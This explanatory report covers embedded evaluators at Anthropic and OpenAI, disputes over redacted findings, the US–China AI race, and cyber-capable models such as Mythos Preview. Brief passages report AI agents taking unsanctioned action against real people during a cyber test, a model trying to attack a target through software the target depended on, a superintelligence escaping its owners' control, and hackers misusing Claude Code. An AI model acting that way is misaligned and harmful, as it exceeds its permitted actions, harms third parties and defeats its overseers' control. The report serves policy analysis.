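Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

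OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six METR employees | Six Apollo employees for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and teams from METR and Goodfire |
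| Access | Tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team, with exceptions such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | What each assessment needs, which may include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks | Apollo may talk freely to pre-approved employees but must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
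| Veto over publication | None | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Only for predefined categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Right to comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Transluce and Apollo may say how they affected their conclusions |

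Anthropic's terms give METR broader access and leave the company fewer grounds for redaction, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, and those at the lowest need its approval to publish.

OpenAI chose more assessors. Transluce will give its full findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can see evidence that the public cannot, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redaction.

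Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can publish what it learns in those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

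Some of the limits reflect a real risk of leaks, because METR works with several competing developers and a careless evaluator could reveal one developer's secrets to another. Anthropic gives this as its reason for withholding model architecture, which it considers easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk. Anthropic also keeps the six embedded employees' work separate from the rest of METR. Whether to share raw chains of thought is a harder choice, because Transluce wants to examine them for signs of deception, but DeepSeek was trying to collect them from Claude.

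An evaluator can have broad access and still lack independence and power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration supports the point about staffing, since METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and later declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

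Paying evaluators creates another conflict of interest. METR accepted no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company that also evaluates its models. Anthropic would prefer that the money come from a pooled fund or governments, and it plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

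### Whose interests does secrecy protect?

METR's November assessment shows how much a company can still withhold. The work began in August, before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was limiting research. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

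Those developers include OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek. If a research method reached only OpenAI, Anthropic would lose an advantage but the United States would not. Publishing the method would give it to everyone, so keeping it out of a public report protects both the company and the country. The same is true of weights, model architecture and detailed instructions for defeating safeguards.

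The national security argument against disclosure is weaker for facts that reveal no method. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A Chinese engineer could do little with that number, though in some race models, just knowing that a rival is moving fast can lead others to cut safety.

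Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Competitors and investors might be interested in that division, but no one could learn from it how to train a model. Without the check, outsiders have to rely on the company's own estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety.

OpenAI made a different choice about what to disclose. Later in November, it published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Rivals can learn from these data how fast OpenAI is improving, but not how it does so. Anthropic's redacted evidence may have been more revealing, so the comparison does not prove that its redactions were excessive.

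Confidential disclosure to a government tests the argument more directly, because rivals would not see the material. In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

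The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but in the letter White did not question the committee's ability to keep the report secret. Unless Anthropic has an unstated security reason, its refusal protects its own commercial position more clearly than it protects the American lead.

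## How is the case for a decisive lead made, and does it hold?

Companies that withhold research methods for the country's sake assume that the American lead is worth protecting. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley agree, but some see safety rules as a handicap that could let China win, while others want to hold China back so that American developers have time to be careful.

### A handicap or a buffer

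The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in an essay that AI safety regulation would handicap American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". On that view, a rule that slows American companies does harm unless it prevents something worse than a Chinese victory.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, reasoned the same way in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded a Biden executive order that had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July with "Winning the Race" in its title, called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging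 state AI laws. Several Trump advisers doubted that AGI was near. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to models.

Amodei made the geopolitical part of the buffer argument in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. It proposed an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly, keep key chips from rivals and gain "robust military superiority". Authoritarian countries could then share in AI's benefits if they became democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected the lead to safety in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons, and argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of that lead time for other purposes, such as extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage.

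| | Safety rules as a handicap | A lead as a safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | China dominates AI | China dominates AI, or a close race produces AI that nobody can control |
| What winning means | The world uses American chips and models | Democracies have much stronger AI than their rivals |
| Safety measures | Remove those that slow developers | Spend part of the lead on them |
| Chips for China | Sell some, so that Chinese developers depend on them | Withhold them |

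Both arguments assume that leadership in AI brings lasting power. Writers call the strongest form of this power a "decisive strategic advantage", one so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader.

### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's *2028* is the most detailed version of the buffer argument. The company published it on May 14, 2026, while Trump was visiting China, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted. The argument has five premises:

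1. **Powerful AI is near.** Anthropic expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028, because compute is growing quickly and AI increasingly helps to build AI.
2. **The countries that build it first shape its rules.** Their political systems influence how safe the technology is and whose interests it serves.
3. **Authoritarian governments would use it dangerously.** Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace those people. An army could also put a new AI ability into the field in "weeks, not years".
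4. **The United States can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.** To do so, it must enforce tighter chip controls and stop Chinese developers from distilling American models.
5. **A near tie weakens safety.** Companies under pressure release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate.

Anthropic avoids the common exaggeration that AI competition has a finish line. It writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests one, and describes an ongoing contest instead. The lead it argues for therefore has to last only long enough for democracies to set the terms on which the world uses powerful AI.

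The paper then describes two versions of 2028.

| | Commanding lead | Near tie |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington did | Closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation | Left the gaps open and allowed more chip sales |
| Best Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, so that China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030 | A few months behind |
| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI, especially in poorer countries |
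| Security | Defenders repair their networks, and the American advantage deters aggression | Chinese military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure |
| Diplomacy | Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance | Authoritarian governments help to set the rules |

The United States could also gain a large lead and take no extra care, or the United States and China could reach a near tie and agree on limits. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls the choice between the original two scenarios a false dichotomy in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

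Some critics object mainly to Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, points out that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. That gives Anthropic an obvious reason to want Chinese competitors restricted. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, who belongs to the handicap camp, accuses Anthropic of using China to justify regulations that would entrench the company.

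Leamer's charge does not fit the paper well, because Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI, but for no new safety rule at home. Leamer argues more convincingly that a model with 80% of the best model's ability at 20% of its price would satisfy most businesses, so China could win customers without reaching the frontier. Anthropic concedes much of this when it includes adoption and distribution among its four fronts.

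### Would an early advantage last?

Ding's most important objection concerns the speed of AI progress. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it by 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is always "two years away from being two years away". But METR found in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports the premise that AI progress is accelerating, though not any particular date for transformative AI.

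A country also has to put its models to use, and Ding expects this to be slow. Ding studied more than ten technologies with uses across the economy and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Even a small OpenAI team that built software entirely with AI had to reorganize its work, and for a time it spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". A reader of ChinAI replied that Ding barely considers what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself.

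A lead matters more when countries adopt new models quickly. Suppose the leader has a new model 18 months before the follower. If each country needs six months to put it to full use, the leader has a year of full use before the follower gets the model. If each country needs ten years, the leader is only 18 months into that process when the follower gets the model.

The answer probably differs by field. Mozilla was making good use of Mythos Preview within weeks, because finding a flaw in software requires no new factory, weapon or chain of command. Reorganizing an army's logistics takes much longer. Anthropic's timeframe of "weeks, not years" is therefore plausible for hacking but much less plausible for military power in general.

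Ding also rejects the idea that China would be better at adopting AI if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though Alibaba is a strong provider. If that pattern holds for AI, a near tie in models would be less dangerous for the United States than Anthropic suggests.

A lead in AI would bring military dominance only if it overcame nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for this in *The Manhattan Trap*: AI must produce a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the leap must leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense nearly perfect. In an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025),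 the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence.

Nobody can test either claim yet. A lead of one or two years would probably give a country an advantage in cyber operations, but there is little evidence that it would make a nuclear-armed rival defenseless.

The premises about rules and repression have a different weakness, which is that China can carry out repression without the world's best language model. It already does so in Xinjiang with facial recognition and communications surveillance. A two-year American lead might delay stronger forms of surveillance by two years, but it would not prevent them. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but doubts that a Chinese AI industry near the frontier would entrench repression worldwide. People once wrongly expected the internet to spread democracy, and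 Ding thinks Anthropic makes the same kind of mistake in expecting Chinese AI to entrench repression.

National control over AI is also less complete than the two scenarios imply. Perplexity, an American company, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, earlier, a version of DeepSeek's R1 it had retrained to remove the censorship. Anthropic's premise is strongest for the rules a government imposes on its own developers, because a lead gives Washington power over the companies that build the best models, if it chooses to use that power.

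### Is China racing to AGI?

China's State Council said in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That is a broad industrial goal, and the evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI is much weaker. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It mainly aims to get AI into industry to help the economy and offset an aging population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

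China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models can lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks AGI will require machines that act in the physical world.

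Spending supports the same conclusion, though less clearly than it did. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion by October 2026. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also cites a 1 trillion yuan investment by Bank of China and official advice that Chinese AI leaders avoid traveling to the United States. The investment and the advice show that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but not that it has adopted AGI as its goal.

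Beijing's treatment of American chips is harder to interpret. After Washington allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. This policy better fits a government that expects a long contest, which might accept slower model development now to give its own chipmakers customers. If Beijing expected the contest to end within two years, it would want every good chip it could get.

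*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concluded that no race to AGI was yet under way, despite the rhetoric. Chinese officials also describe the main dangers differently from American AI executives. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, September 2026) quoted Chinese experts who rejected a "winner-takes-all" view of AI. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so it shows the message Beijing wants to send but not necessarily its plans.

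How much this matters depends on the argument. The near tie Anthropic describes could happen even if China only followed closely, by renting chips and distilling American models. Aschenbrenner's case depends more on the prediction that the Chinese government will "wake up" to AGI and then try to get there first. Chinese companies are already competing hard, and the leaders of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The government could adopt their goal later.

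### Have chip controls widened the gap?

The United States imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. Defenders of the controls say China would otherwise have caught up. Critics say the controls pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and Chinese chipmakers to become independent.

Anthropic's best evidence comes from Chinese executives. Those at leading AI developers name scarce compute as a main constraint, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic also disputes the claim that scarcity produces cleverer methods, arguing that researchers discover those methods by running experiments, which need compute, so the country with more chips should find more of them. Beijing was also spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the export controls began.

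Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, makes the opposing case in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Triolo estimates that the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which would have paid for research. China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chance that the controls encouraged innovation in China is no smaller than the chance that they held it back.

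The record supports parts of both accounts. China remains far behind in chips but much less so in models, where its lag showed no clear trend until the second half of 2026. Smuggled and rented chips partly explain why its models lag less than its chips. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

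Even defenders of the controls complain about enforcement. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs) that new front companies appear faster than regulators can list them. Chung would let Chinese customers lease American compute through the cloud instead of buying chips, because the US government could cut off a lease in a crisis. Sacks would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies can buy American chips for use at home, Huawei will have more of its own chips to sell abroad.

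The table gives a rough check on the promised lead of 12 to 24 months, using Scott Alexander's assumption that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. It starts from the current lag of about four to eight months and adds only the effect of a larger compute advantage.

| American compute relative to China's | Extra lead | Total lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times (installed today) | None | 4 to 8 months |
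| 11 times (the forecast Anthropic cites for tighter controls) | 2 to 5 months | 6 to 13 months |
| 25 times (roughly Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's) | 7 to 13 months | 11 to 21 months |

On these figures, tighter chip controls would reach only the bottom of Anthropic's range, unless they made China rely almost entirely on its own chips. Any further lead would have to come from stopping distillation. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot's fear of losing its overseas compute suggest that both measures can work. But the conversion overstates today's lead, since it implies that the current sevenfold advantage should already be worth ten to 20 months. Copying, rented chips and efficient methods have probably narrowed the gap.

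Chip controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese developers, though by less than the gap in chips suggests. Whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks depends partly on how soon AI transforms national power. If that happens by 2028, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s matters little. If it takes more than a decade, as Ding expects, the United States could gain a few years of advantage and then face a rival it can no longer restrict.

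### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

A larger lead increases safety in the 2013 race model, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. That assumption is the weak point in the argument. Ding cites their work against Anthropic's fifth premise, pointing to a passage in which additional teams sometimes reduce the danger. That passage concerns the number of competitors, so it does not refute the link between a lead and safety.

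Anthropic's own conduct provides some support. The company restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the best Chinese models were probably more than half a year behind. A close Chinese rival might have made that decision harder. But Anthropic restricted the model even though it had American rivals close behind it.

Those American rivals are the larger problem. If China fell two years behind, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be as close to one another as before. The three companies in Gan's model race hard even though they have no foreign competitor. A government could use a national lead to impose caution, but a single company would still have little room to be cautious voluntarily.

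The American government would then have to want that caution. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In its scenario of a commanding lead, Anthropic's May paper mentions "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, but does not describe any developer using it to delay a model. The paper did not call for slower development, though Amodei has since done so.

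A leader may also have good reason to keep racing. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, discuss contests with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. If AI that is 5% better than a rival's brings a 5% gain, AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. A leader in such a contest has the most to gain from extending its lead and the most to lose from "cashing in" part of it.

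Goldstein and Salib reach the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's about a near tie. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race. They therefore propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier, which would give both countries powerful AI at about the same time.

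Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead gives Washington more to offer and more to threaten with, but less reason to accept limits on itself. It may also leave Beijing with little to lose by cheating, as in the "subversion" outcome that Roussel and colleagues describe. A near tie gives both countries a reason to make a deal, but each must trust that the other is not about to pull ahead. Neither side of this dispute has much direct evidence.

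### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the strongest assumptions behind a race, namely that the first country with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that even under these assumptions, a country would have to overcome three dangers in turn to benefit from winning.

The first danger is war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, perhaps by attacking data centers or chip factories and hoping that the war stays limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

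- China does not realize what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely, because such a project would need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity.
- China expects to win the race itself. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack if they can't.

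A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very fast to stop rivals from keeping up, which would leave less time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people power over everyone else in the country, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to defend.

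Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither raced, and call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. Their table assigns the 2 to the country that holds back, but their explanation makes sense only if it goes to the one that races.

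With the corrected payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine (11%) chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could be enough. But the result depends on a payoff of 0 for a country that holds back alone, and they also say that a government regards being at an enemy's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −10, the required chance rises to 58%, and verification has to be much better.

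They may also be too optimistic about inspection, because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI development. But in 2026 the leading developers are commercial companies, and Anthropic plans the compute for its research and its customers as a single pool. An inspector could easily find the data centers but would have more trouble telling what they were being used for.

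The trap applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's argument than to Anthropic's, because Anthropic mostly describes a contest for general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. But Anthropic also hopes for an "overwhelming AI advantage" that deters aggression. A lead large enough to be decisive would threaten China's survival, so pursuing it could provoke Beijing to attack.

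### How likely is a war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues revisited these dangers in October 2026. Two of the three had written *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper partly develops their earlier view. Their "triple risk" consists of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first is easy to overlook for Americans who argue for racing, because they tend to assume that the United States would win a harder race.

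They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centers over activity that looks harmless. The danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, which adds to the danger because each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

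Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is the most likely place for such a crisis. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of an invasion, though the ruling shows only what the game's designers expected.

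Rendall and colleagues also list what Aschenbrenner's plan requires. The United States must reach superintelligence without provoking an attack. It must then intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm China without unacceptable harm. American leaders must also still care about safety once they have that power. Each step could fail, and the plan works only if all of them succeed.

Their alternative starts with research that one country can do alone. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align AI has good reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods does not require either country to trust the other, though some methods may also make models more capable.

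### A "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the risks and governance of AI, questions whether the race exists in the form its promoters describe. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

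Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because telling it could make it true. If American leaders keep saying that they will use AI to dominate the world, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to get there first. There are already signs of a milder effect. The United States released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before China's main AI conference opened in Shanghai. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

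The charge that the race is a fiction is convincing about Beijing's published plans, which do not describe a race to superintelligence. It is less convincing about the whole contest, because Chinese developers are competing at the frontier, the Chinese military is buying their models, and a government can keep its most ambitious projects secret. The charge also does not answer Anthropic's concern about what China could do with strong models that it acquired without racing.

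Official Chinese thinking may be changing, too. TC260's September 2026 framework warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself, the development that would make a lead most valuable. A government that believes this has more reason to fear both the technology and the possibility that the United States will develop self-improving AI first.

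## What do models that can hack change?

A lead of a few months is most likely to matter in hacking, because a country can use a new ability within weeks. Hacking is also where a safety measure can most easily give a country an advantage too. A program's maker can use a model to find unknown flaws and repair them, while a criminal or a spy can use one to find the same flaws and break in.

A cyber-capable model is therefore a hazard, a weapon and a defense. If a developer sells one to everybody, some attackers will use it. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, though Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that they got into only a handful. Giving the model only to chosen defenders makes misuse harder. If those defenders are mostly in the developer's own country, that country also gets safer networks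 than its rivals, and perhaps a better tool for spying on them.

The model can also be dangerous without a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, had tried to attack a target through software the target depended on.

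### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not offer the model to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

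Several of the flaws were decades old. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them.

The model was harder to contain than an ordinary hacking tool for two reasons. First, its users did not need to be experts. Gordon Goldstein recounts in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Anthropic engineers with no security training could give it a task in the evening and find a working exploit the next morning. Second, Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so any company that builds a model sufficiently good at programming may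 also make it good at hacking, even unintentionally.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. Such safeguards are difficult to build because a defender checking a program for flaws and an attacker looking for a way in may make nearly the same request. A filter that blocks both stops defenders from using the model to find flaws in their own software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to release this version generally. Anthropic may therefore have lost fewer sales from the restriction than the announcement suggested.

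### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

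Anthropic widened access in stages. On June 2, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. A week later the company released Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 passed requests about hacking and other risky subjects to an older, weaker model. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, including access to its most capable models with fewer filters.

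The public therefore waited nine weeks for the model's general abilities and longer for its hacking abilities.

### What defenders achieved

Mozilla has published the most detailed results, which cover its Firefox browser. It was not a member of Glasswing but got the model through earlier work with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026.

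Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks that number down. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, and Mozilla fixed those 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, using Mythos Preview, other AI models, and older methods in roughly equal parts. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, although an attacker usually needs to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

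Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, Bobby Holley, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the reasoning is that a program contains a finite number of defects and defenders can now find them all. An elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs Mozilla had seen, but no team of people could have found so many so quickly.

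Mozilla's results were partly due to preparation. It had already built a system for finding, checking and sorting bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy, and its monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. When Mythos Preview arrived, the staff only had to swap models. More than 100 people then wrote or reviewed the fixes. A defender without such a system or staff would have gained much less from the same model.

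The Glasswing partners had similar success, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, according to the first progress update from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. But by May 22 Anthropic had reported only 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

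### How soon others caught up

On launch day, Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. One did so in about three weeks.

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

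OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the simulated network attack. On April 30, AISI reported that it had also solved 71.4% of the hardest standalone hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The simulated network had no active defenses, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Two companies reached the same level at almost the same time, which fits Anthropic's view that hacking skill comes with general progress.

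Progress had already been speeding up. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025, it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the trend.

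By August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to develop working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. It gave Astra the rating in September and said it needed additional safeguards before release. According to SecurityWeek, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

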